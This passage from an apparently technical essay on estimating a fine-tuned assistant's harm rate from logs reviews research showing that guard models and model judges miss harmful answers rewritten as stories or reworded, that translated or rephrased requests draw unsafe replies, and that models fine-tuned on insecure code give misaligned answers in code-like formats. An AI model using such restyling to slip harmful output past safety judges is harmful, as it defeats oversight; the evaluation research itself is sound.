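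Khan and colleagues also consider monotonicity, the assumption that the expected outcome never falls as a risk score rises. This assumption requires neither L nor an embedding. The upper limit for an unlogged answer is the lowest estimated harm among logged answers with the same or a higher score. If the score is the recommended dose and the log gives an expected harm of 0.02 at 50 mg and 0.10 at 100 mg, the harm at 75 mg lies between 0.02 and 0.10. At 200 mg the upper limit is 1, because the log has no dose of 200 mg or more.

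A single score also avoids most of the need for extra data that comes with high dimension. At the rate that Khan and colleagues expect for this case, halving the mean squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data. But it is hard to find a score that orders answers by harm. For example, a dose can be dangerous if it is too low or too high, and the right dose depends on the patient. A classifier trained on the log could provide a more general score, but it might give a low score to a new kind of fault. Combining monotonicity with the Lipschitz condition could tighten the bounds, but Khan and colleagues show that uncovered cases can then limit one another, so the simple formula no longer gives the tightest bound.

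The evaluator can also keep the Lipschitz condition and learn a different distance from labeled examples. If the distance between two texts were the difference in their expected harm, L = 1 would always be enough. Cao moves toward such a distance by reweighting the dimensions of existing embeddings. The method uses triples of an original sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, and gives more weight to dimensions that place the original closer to the paraphrase than to the negation. Because the evaluator constructs the examples, they can include dangerous edits that never appear in the log, but not faults that nobody has thought of.

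Kadadekar found that harm labels can improve on similarity to safe responses, which did little better than chance. In the same embeddings, a linear classifier trained on safe and unsafe responses ranked a safe response above an unsafe one with a probability of 0.632 to 0.843. Even at the top of this range, it ordered about one pair in six incorrectly. A simpler method, which uses the difference between the average safe and average unsafe embeddings, recovered most of the classifier's performance with 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses. A log with a harm rate of 1% would need roughly 8,000 to 63,000 entries to contain that many.

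Training can also make the distance look better than it is. A model that fits the logged labels closely will put the harmful and harmless answers in the log far apart, so an L estimated from those answers will be too small. The evaluator should therefore estimate L on labelled texts that were not used in training, preferably including some from the target model.

Some distinctions are better handled by explicit rules. Spaanderman and colleagues recommend separate yes-or-no or categorical variables for negation, uncertainty and conditional statements. For medical advice, an evaluator could extract the medicine, dose, negations and warnings from each answer and use a logged answer as evidence only when all of these match. The Lipschitz condition would then apply only to the remaining differences in wording, where a small L is more plausible. But fewer logged answers would match, so the uncovered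 share would increase, and a mistake in extracting the dose would have the same effect as using an embedding that ignored the dose.

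## Rewording an answer can change its harm label

Suppose an evaluator matches doses, negations and warnings correctly, so that every new answer is exactly as harmful as the logged answer it matches. The two answers could still get different harm labels, because the log records the label a judge (a person or a model) gave each answer, and wording as well as content can affect that label. Carrying a label over therefore assumes both that the two answers are equally harmful and that the judge would label them the same way.

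Dropping "not" from an answer changes its true harm, so its label should change too. But rewording can also change the label when the true harm stays the same. For example, a judge might label "Take two tonight" harmful and "Two tablets tonight will make up for the missed one" harmless, even if they are equally dangerous. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful answers the judge labels harmless, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers it labels harmful. These errors can make the labelled harm rate higher or lower than the true harm rate.

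### Paraphrases and guard models

Guard models are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Companies use them to filter a product's answers, and researchers use them as judges. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models on responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote the responses and several paraphrases of each. The same model then checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

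Each guard model gave every text a safety score from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 counting as unsafe. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase of a response received the opposite label.

| Guard model | Original score 0–0.25 (unsafe) | Original score 0.25–0.75 | Original score 0.75–1 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
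| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

When the researchers split all the responses at 0.5, the flip rate was 59% to 80% for those first labelled unsafe and 0.5% to 4.3% for those first labelled safe. A "safe" label therefore seems much more likely than an "unsafe" one to stay the same after paraphrasing.

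However, a stable label can be wrong, since a judge that labeled everything safe would never change its label. ShieldGemma 9B rarely changed a confident "safe" label, but it matched human labels on only 48% of BeaverTails, a safety benchmark.

The high flip rates for unsafe labels don't show that the guard models miss harmful answers either. Suppose 1,000 responses are all harmless and a judge wrongly flags 1% of wordings at random. About ten responses are first labelled unsafe, and nearly all of them flip when reworded, while any one paraphrase flips only about 1% of the others. In one of the paper's examples, the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, which counts as unsafe, and rewording it as another refusal corrected this false alarm by raising the score to 0.98.

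The rates also depend on the number of paraphrases. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 5% chance of flipping the label, 40% of responses would have at least one flip. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses fell in the lowest score range.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the true harm. Of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent in a standard set of sentence pairs, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Accepting only Qwen's most confident decisions raised this to 92%, but it then found fewer than 7% of the pairs that people had rated as very similar. One pair in the study was "Don't let anyone in" (scored 0.21) and "Prevent any unauthorized access" (scored 0.90), which arguably mean different things.

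A smaller test avoids this problem because people wrote and checked the paraphrases. Llama Guard 3 8B gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average score of 0.98 across many prompts. But for at least one prompt, the scores for this refusal and a longer one differed by 0.96.

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned each guard model to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Using the average score as the target pushed the models towards calling everything safe and made them less accurate, so the researchers chose a more cautious target. The flip rate, averaged over the models and the three score ranges, fell from 36% to 15%, and accuracy on BeaverTails improved for five of the six models. With the responses split at 0.5, however, only labels that started as unsafe became consistently more stable. Flips from safe to unsafe became more common in five models, rising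 from 0.8% to 3.6% in ShieldGemma 2B.

The guard models were much less stable when the paraphrases imitated legal language, Shakespeare, melodrama or pirate talk. Before the extra training, 6% to 49% of responses that started with a confident "safe" label had at least one flip, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Training reduced this rate in three models and raised it in the other three. A fine-tuned assistant with a new style could therefore get different labels even if the judge handles ordinary paraphrases well.

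### Style and layout

Researchers need human labels for restyled answers to find out whether a new style hides harm or only removes false alarms. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, from a dataset for comparing safety judges. They had the language model Mistral Nemo rewrite each one as bullet points, as formal news and as a story, with instructions to change only the style and keep the same information. Human annotators then labeled the rewrites without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting had hardly changed the true harm.

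The false-negative rates of the four judges were as follows.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Rewriting the responses as stories made the HarmBench classifier miss 12 more of the 50 harmful ones, which raised its false-negative rate by 0.24. Its false-positive rate fell from 0.22 to 0.14, so the story format made it more lenient overall. Llama Guard's false-positive rate rose instead, from 0.12 to 0.18. Bullet points improved the accuracy of all four judges, but only by one or two responses in 100.

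Rewriting a whole response changes many things at once. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead kept 600 replies unchanged and added a fixed piece of text before or after each one. When the added text changed only the tone, it flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of any other model-based judge's. For comparison, when the judges saw the same text three times, GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of replies and DeepSeek-Chat on 4.8%. Tone alone had a small effect on most judges, and the results for individual additions were only suggestive after correction for the number of tests.

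Human reviewers also examined 100 flips from the study, including some where the added text made new claims. They confirmed 90 as judge errors and attributed the other 10 to wrong labels in the original benchmark.

Judges may pick up such habits from their training data. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) notes that models often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, and that safe answers about misinformation often cite sources. A judge can learn to treat the apology or citation as a sign of safety. If fine-tuning makes an assistant apologise less, the judge may label its answers differently even though they give the same advice.

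Responses that are close in an embedding space can also get different harm labels. *D-Judge* (2026) describes rewrites designed to shift Llama Guard's estimated probability that a response was unsafe. Their average similarity to the originals was still 0.85 to 0.87.

### The judge's own instructions

When the judge is a general-purpose language model, its labels also depend on how the evaluator words the instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under twelve sets of instructions.

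All twelve prompts used the same definition of harm. Each prompt instructed the judge to assess the response either claim by claim or as a whole, and either gave the judge the role of an expert or used neutral language. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

The measured harm rate of the same DeepSeek V3 responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 percentage points, depending on the instructions. With a release limit of 20%, the responses would pass under some instructions and fail under others. Rewording alone, within one combination, accounted for a swing of up to 20.1 points. The swing averaged 13.4 points over the six models but was only 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

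Most of the disagreement was about copyright, where the harm rate varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all. Harm rates for a log of medical advice may therefore vary much less than those for copyright, although five points would still matter if the limit were 5%. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions were most accurate, and did not measure how much the verdicts would vary if the judge simply repeated the task.

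Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured that variation in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They reworded the safety policy that judges apply to records of AI agents' actions, and three people certified that each rewording meant the same as the original. For three of four small judge models, the rewordings flipped 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts, after subtracting the rate of flips from repeating the same prompt. With DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy flipped 9.1% of verdicts.

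The newer and larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no extra flips, but 6.3% of its repeated verdicts disagreed when nothing had changed. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of the small judges' verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. These flips are appropriate because the standard had changed, but they mean that labels made under different policies can't go into the same calculation. A usable log has to record the judge's version, its full instructions and the policy it applied.

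### Missing harm when the meaning is covered

In the first version of the forgotten-tablet problem, the old assistant gives answer C ("Take two tonight") with probability 0.10 and the new one gives it with probability 0.30, so its density ratio is 3. C is fully harmful. Now suppose that C stands for every wording of this advice, so the log fully covers its meaning.

The old assistant writes in a storytelling style, and its judge misses 36% of harmful answers, the same rate as the HarmBench classifier. In a log of 1,000 answers, about 100 give advice C, but the judge labels only 64 harmful. Reweighting gives 64 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.192 as C's contribution to the new harm rate, while the true contribution is 0.30.

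If fine-tuning also replaces the stories with plainer prose, the same judge might miss only 12% of harmful answers. It would then label 0.30 × 0.88 = 0.264 of the new assistant's answers as harmful cases of C. The labels carried over from the log leave out harm that this judge would catch in the new wording. If fine-tuning instead replaced plain prose with stories, the two figures would be reversed.

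| Log style | New assistant's style | True harm from C | Estimate from logged labels | Estimate from labelling the new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | Plain | 0.300 | 0.192 | 0.264 |
| Plain | Storytelling | 0.300 | 0.264 | 0.192 |

In the second case, new labels would be less accurate than the logged ones and would make a storytelling assistant look safer than a plain one that gives the same advice.

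The usual worst-case bound does not account for this, because it adds only the uncovered share, which is zero here since every new answer has a logged counterpart with the same meaning. Reweighting by group is justified by the condition of no direct effect. That condition holds for the true harm but fails for the label, because the wording affects the label even when the meaning stays the same.

### Human labels, rewordings and corrections

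The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of the answers and use their labels as the standard. In the study by Eiras and colleagues, human labels barely changed with style, although the set of responses was small. Human labeling is expensive and people disagree about borderline cases, so most evaluators want to combine a few human labels with many from a model.

**Labelling several rewordings.** An evaluator can rewrite each logged answer in several styles, including the style expected from the new model, and have the judge label every version. Counting the answer as harmful if any version gets that label gives a cautious bound. This catches harm that the judge misses in some styles but not others, but it also increases false alarms. With ten versions and an independent false-positive rate of 5% for each, about 40% of harmless answers would count as harmful. People also need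 to check that the rewrites keep the true harm unchanged, because Qwen's mistakes show that a small model can't reliably do so.

Judging the same text repeatedly is not a substitute for judging reworded versions of it. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, one change of tone flipped 4.8% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. Taking the majority of three judgements of the same text reduced this only to 4.5%.

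**Correcting for measured error.** Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical screening. The evaluator estimates the judge's error rates on a calibration set, which is a sample of answers with both human and judge labels. Written for harm, the correction is

true harm rate = (r − a) / (1 − a − m),

where r is the labelled harm rate, a is the false-positive rate and m is the false-negative rate. The formula follows from r = (true harm rate) × (1 − m) + (1 − true harm rate) × a.

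Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the average harmfulness of the new answers differs from that of the calibration set. But it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and a change in style can alter them.

Suppose a new assistant writes in the storytelling style and 10% of its answers are harmful. The HarmBench classifier would label 0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.14 = 19% of its answers harmful. Correcting this figure with the error rates for the original style gives (0.19 − 0.22) / 0.66, or about −5%, so the evaluator would report a harm rate of zero. Using the storytelling error rates instead gives (0.19 − 0.14) / 0.50 = 10%, the true rate.

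*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure with real data. Gemma 3's accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. But when the same judge error rates were used for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

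Fiedler recommends checking J = 1 − a − m for each model and comparing J between models. A small J makes the correction unstable because the formula divides by it, and a large difference means that the models should not share error rates. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning. But passing the check doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically distinguishable from zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

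Calibrating on human-labelled answers from the target model itself is safer. A method called PPI++ starts from the average human label on those answers and adjusts it using a judge's labels on a larger set. If the judge is poor, PPI++ gives the judge's labels little weight. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

When harm is rare, correcting the judge's estimate can be less efficient than using the human labels alone. Suppose the true harm rate is 1%, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Even with unlimited judge labels, estimating the false-positive rate from 1,000 harmless answers leaves a margin of about ±1.6 percentage points on the corrected harm rate. If people instead label 1,000 of the target model's answers directly, the margin is about ±0.6 points. Lee and colleagues find that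 their correction improves most on human labels alone when the true rate is near one half and the judge is accurate.

A developer who makes a promise before fine-tuning has no answers from the target model to calibrate on. The earlier bound H ≤ N · H₀ + U can still hold if H₀ is the logging model's true harm rate, the density ratio of each covered group is at most N, and true harm does not vary within a group. Because the judge catches a share 1 − m of the harmful answers in the log, H₀ is at most r₀ / (1 − m), where r₀ is the labelled harm rate of the log. The bound becomes

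H ≤ N · r₀ / (1 − m) + U.

With r₀ = 0.8%, m = 0.36, N = 2 and U = 1%, the limit is 3.5%, compared with 2.6% if the developer trusts the labels. Only the judge's errors on the old assistant's answers matter here, so a later change in style does not affect m. But measuring m takes work, because people have to look for harm among the answers the judge called harmless. If the judge gave no false positives in this example, 1,000 such answers would contain only four or five harmful ones.

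## Rewording a prompt can change the model's behaviour

Every probability in a coverage claim, such as the logging model's p₀(y | x), depends on the exact text of the prompt x. If a user rewords the question as x′, the model computes new probabilities, p₀(y | x′). Answers logged for x are evidence about x′ only if the model behaves similarly on both prompts.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 answers to "I forgot last night's blood-pressure tablet. What should I do?" As in the original toy problem, the old assistant gives answer A (harmless) with probability 0.70, B (harm 0.5) with 0.20 and C (harm 1) with 0.10, so its harm rate is 0.20. Other users type "missed bp pill last nite, what now". If the old assistant gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 for that wording, its harm rate is 0.40. The rate is higher only because the probabilities of the answers have changed. Each answer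 is as harmful as before, and the judge labels it the same way.

Treating the two wordings as interchangeable is therefore an assumption about the model, and it doesn't follow from any assumption about harm. Even if harm satisfies a Lipschitz condition, the model's probabilities can change with the wording. As with a shift inside a group of answers, the error is at most the share of probability that moves between answers. Here that share and the actual error are both 0.20.

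An evaluator who can read probabilities can avoid the assumption by dividing the target model's probability of a logged answer given x′ by the logging model's probability of that answer given x. This density ratio accounts for both the new model and the new wording, but the answer must still be equally harmful after either prompt. Without probabilities, the evaluator needs evidence on how much wording matters.

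### Early evidence from accuracy tests

Much of the early evidence concerns accuracy on benchmark tasks. Sclar and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread, which changes the separators, letter case and spacing in a prompt and measures how widely the scores vary. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the largest effect of prompt formatting in earlier research was 76 percentage points, on one collection of tasks. In its own experiments, changing only the separator between worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a later evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

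Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They attribute much of the variation to rigid scoring methods that reject correct answers phrased in unexpected ways, and conclude that modern models are more robust to rewording than researchers had believed. A study of harm faces the same difficulty, because a judge can mislabel reworded answers. It also has to separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the random variation between answers to the same prompt.

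### One harmful request in five forms

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, set out to separate these effects. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and used five forms of each: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Five models received the same texts at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the models tested, judged whether each response gave usable harmful content. Its judgements closely matched a human annotator's on a sample of 185 responses, including the Chinese and mixed-language ones.

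The table shows the share of requests that received an unsafe response. The third column is the simple average of the five published rates.

| Model | Original form | Average of five forms | Worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
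| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

The last column is the union over forms, which counts a request if any of its five forms drew an unsafe response. This rate is 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the rate for the worst single form, because the forms that draw unsafe responses vary by request. Between 5% and 13% of all requests drew a safe response in the original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form.

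To check whether these changes were random, Zhou and colleagues sent each request in its original form five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Nearly all of DeepSeek's repeated responses differed in wording, but none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe with either model (95% upper limit: 1%). Changes in the meaning of the requests don't explain the result either. When the researchers counted only rewordings that the judge considered faithful to the original intent, the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

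The unsafe rate averaged over the five models varied much less, staying between 8% and 13% for every form. No form had the highest unsafe rate for every model, and the original form's rate was above the five-form average for three of the five models. A benchmark that uses only the original wording therefore underestimates the union but doesn't consistently underestimate the average.

Individual models were less stable than the overall average. GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5% when the request was in Chinese, the only statistically reliable increase among the 20 comparisons with the original form. Five comparisons showed reliable decreases. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 18.9% to 6.8% when the request became an indirect question, although that rewording kept the original intent in only 82% of cases. The tests could miss moderate effects, so wording may also have made a difference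 in the other 14 comparisons.

The size of the union depends on the forms the researchers chose. Three of the four rewordings used the same machine-translation tools, so they may tend to fail on the same requests. The forms are also not a random sample of the ways people write. On average, one form found 53% of the requests in the union and three found 85%, but these figures apply only to these five forms. A sixth form could add requests to the union but not remove any.

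Testing at temperature 0 is another limit, since deployed assistants often sample at higher temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that one run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the label from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. At the higher temperature, an evaluator would need several answers to each form of a request to tell the effect of wording from chance, and each extra answer would give the request another chance to enter the union.

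### When an average is enough

A harm rate is itself an average over prompts. Let r(i, f) be the model's harm rate when request i arrives in form f, and let q(f | i) be the share of users with that request who write it in that form. Then

H = average over requests i of Σ q(f | i) · r(i, f),

where the sum runs over the forms. If rewording makes ten requests unsafe and ten others safe, and all of these are equally common, H does not change. An evaluator who wants to bound H therefore doesn't need the model to treat every pair of wordings alike. It is enough that the log contains requests and forms in the same proportions as future use, which a random sample of real users' prompts provides as long as their habits stay the same.

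If a log has only one wording per request, the evaluator must make a further assumption. If the mix of forms is the same for every request, H is a weighted average of the rates for each form, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on these 370 requests, equally weighted, that limit is 14.9%. But the wording people choose may depend on what they are asking, and each request could arrive mainly in the form that the model handles worst. The limit is then the union, 27.8%. An evaluator who shows that wording and request are unrelated can use the lower limit. Both limits apply only to the five forms tested.

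The worst case for forms absent from the log is again full harm, so if 3% of future prompts take such forms, they add at most three percentage points to the bound.

An average that stays stable under one kind of rewording may change under another. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared 200 English requests with translated versions that also varied some details. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to the originals but gave them to 13.7% of the translated prompts. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's rate fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. If half of Olmo's users wrote in the other languages, its rate of unsafe answers to such requests would be about 7%, but the rate measured from an English-only log would be zero.

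The effect of rewording also depends on the source of the prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt template. On one set of prompts, the paraphrases drew unsafe answers more often than the main template from all seven models examined, by up to 3.7 percentage points, but on the other set they did not. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing a short, direct request mostly restates it, whereas paraphrasing a longer prompt can change its framing.

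There is some evidence of stability outside safety benchmarks. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts and detected no reliable shift in four models' average choices about what to protect first. Those choices don't measure harm, so the result adds only a little support.

An average is not enough when the claim concerns each request separately, such as "no more than 5% of dangerous requests will ever get a harmful answer". It is also not enough when one person can try several wordings and needs only one harmful answer. If someone tries all five forms in separate conversations, the relevant figure is the union. Within one conversation, earlier attempts become part of the prompt, which can change the result again.

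### Refusals among near-equivalent harmless prompts

Refusals show how similar averages can hide different behaviour. They also affect what a log contains, because a refusal replaces the advice the model would otherwise have given. If the old assistant refuses one wording of a question about doses but answers another, a log with only the refused wording contains no evidence about the advice in that answer.

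In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, some of which look risky, by writing five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts and keeping those that passed checks on similarity and safety. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts (4.65% and 4.66%), but their "confusion rates" were 40.88% and 0.40%.

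For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. They then compute a score from differences in token embeddings, token probabilities and how predictable the two texts are to the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score is at least 0.75, so these figures are not the share of clusters in which a paraphrase turned an answer into a refusal.

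The threshold magnifies the difference between the models. Mistral's average score was 0.737 and Qwen's was 0.670, with most scores within a few hundredths of the average, so many of Mistral's scores lie just above the 0.75 threshold and almost none of Qwen's do. The accepted neighbours can also come from a different cluster. The study supports the general point that a refusal rate does not describe how refusals are distributed among similar prompts, but it does not show that Mistral reverses its decisions a hundred times as often as Qwen.

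Zhou and colleagues measured this more directly by counting how many of 250 harmless prompts a model answered in their original form but refused in at least one other form. The share ranged from 6% for the two GPT models to 18% for DeepSeek-V3, comparable to the 5% to 13% of harmful requests that became unsafe. Wording may therefore affect models' decisions in general, without consistently making them less safe. The comparison is only approximate because the harmful and harmless prompts covered different topics.

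*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ordinary classification tasks, using nine versions of each task's prompt that combined three phrasings with three sets of instructions about the answer format. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and the persona that the prompt told the model to adopt, and the prompt version affected them least.

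Even so, format instructions had a large effect on some models. When asked how offensive a text was, Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the time if it could answer freely, compared with 23% across all formats. A model's logged multiple-choice answers could therefore be a poor guide to its free-text answers to the same questions.

### Whitespace and templates

The company chooses most of the formatting around a user's words. A chat template adds markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's, and some systems also supply the first few characters of the answer. The model bases the rest of its answer partly on these characters.

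Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the characters before the first word of a model's answer can greatly change how often the answer is harmful. They gave 200 unsafe prompts to the base version of Olmo-3-7B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. They fixed the opening of its answer to the same word and comma, and sampled eight continuations for each prompt. 42.4% of responses were harmful when a space preceded the word, compared with 0.2% when a full stop and two line breaks replaced the space. The rate was 27.3% when the researchers did not fix the opening.

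Wang and colleagues propose that the explanation lies in the training data. In one stage of Olmo's training, the same word opens 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. After the line breaks, the model tended to write out its reasoning about the request and then refuse. After the space, it gave much shorter responses and often complied.

The effect does not hold for all models. On two Qwen3 base models, the version with line breaks reduced refusals of unsafe prompts. Assistants with safety training may react less strongly. An evaluator should therefore not treat either layout as safe in general. Because whitespace can change a model's behaviour, a log needs the exact characters that the model received, including the template and any supplied opening. Many data pipelines strip or standardise whitespace before storing text.

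The same study shows that fine-tuning can change an answer by changing how it opens. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the probability of Olmo's reasoning opening from 0.14 to 0.65, so the opening alone contributes a density ratio of about 4.6. The probabilities of later tokens changed little given the opening. If something similar happened in a health assistant, the new harm rate would depend mainly on how often each opening occurred and how harmful the answers that followed it were. A log with enough labelled answers for each common opening could then be quite informative about that rate.

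Different templates can also change the measured effect of training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared models before and after distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Distillation made the models less safe both with and without the chat template, but the size of the drop in safety depended on the format. A test in one format may therefore show that a new model is less safe but give the wrong figure for how much less safe it is in use.

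### Fine-tuned models

A company could test several wordings on the old assistant and find that it treats them alike, but fine-tuning can make the new assistant treat them differently.

Earlier work had found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked them eight general questions, 100 times each. They repeated the test with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) that asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, a format resembling the code in the training data.

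| Model and share of insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, standard format | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in the code-like format. An evaluator with a log of its answers in both formats could therefore have concluded that format made no difference. Fine-tuning left the rate almost unchanged in one format and raised it by more than 20 percentage points in the other. An evaluator who had checked a limit on density ratios only on standard prompts would learn nothing from it about this increase.

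In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The harmless conversations reduced its rate of misaligned answers in the code-like format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate in the standard format.

These experiments used deliberately bad data, and the researchers knew which format to try. Ordinary medical fine-tuning may have no comparable effect. But a company also knows what its own fine-tuning data look like, so it can include prompts with the same layout, instructions and subject matter when it tests the new model.

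Even with fixed prompts, the safety score of a fine-tuned model depends on details of the set-up. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general-purpose datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which control the chance elements in training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

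Fine-tuning on either dataset substantially raised both models' scores, but the scores also varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, using the same data and settings, Llama scored 0.73 after four passes with one seed and 0.82 with another. Random sampling of answers accounts for part of such a gap. With 440 requests and a true score of 0.78, the scores from five runs of one unchanged model would typically span less than 0.05. The 0.09 gap is larger, but it is the largest of many comparisons, so it overstates the usual effect of the seed.

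Repeated tests of a single model also gave a wider range of scores after fine-tuning than before. A higher sampling temperature raised the average score for Llama but made no clear difference for Mistral. The training data had a much larger effect. Harmfulness scores were much lower when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions instead of those in the datasets, so the fine-tuning process alone does not explain most of the loss of safety.

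The study shows that a bound measured on one fine-tuned model may not hold for another trained by the same recipe. A company that retrains its assistant with a new seed has a new target model, so it has to estimate the density ratios and the uncovered share again. The study used only one English wording of each request, so it does not show whether fine-tuning makes models more sensitive to wording.

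## Conversations of several turns

A company can choose which wordings of a question to test but has no control over what users write after the assistant answers. The prefix for the assistant's second answer (everything in the conversation before that answer) includes its first answer and the user's reply, so a new model changes its own later prompts.

In the second version of the forgotten-tablet problem, the old assistant never says "Take two tonight", while the new one says it in 30% of conversations. Some users will then write back that they took two and feel dizzy. The log contains neither that message nor a response to it. Reviewers could label "Take two tonight" as harmful, but the evaluator still wouldn't know what users write next or how the new assistant responds.

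Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, tested how much a recorded conversation depends on the model that took part in it. A simulated user discussed tasks with changing requirements, and a verifier decided whether the model's final answer met them. The researchers selected cases in which one model had passed and another had failed. When they gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8% of the failures became passes. When they gave the passing model the user messages from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% of the passes became failures. Only 3.6% of verdicts changed when a model received the user messages from its own earlier run.

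These rates come from cases chosen because two models disagreed, so they overstate the effect on a typical conversation. They also measure task success, not harm. Across 200 test cases, the pass rate was 35.0% when recorded user messages were replayed and 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted to the model. The average pass rate can therefore stay nearly the same even when replay changes many individual verdicts.

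### The density ratio of a conversation

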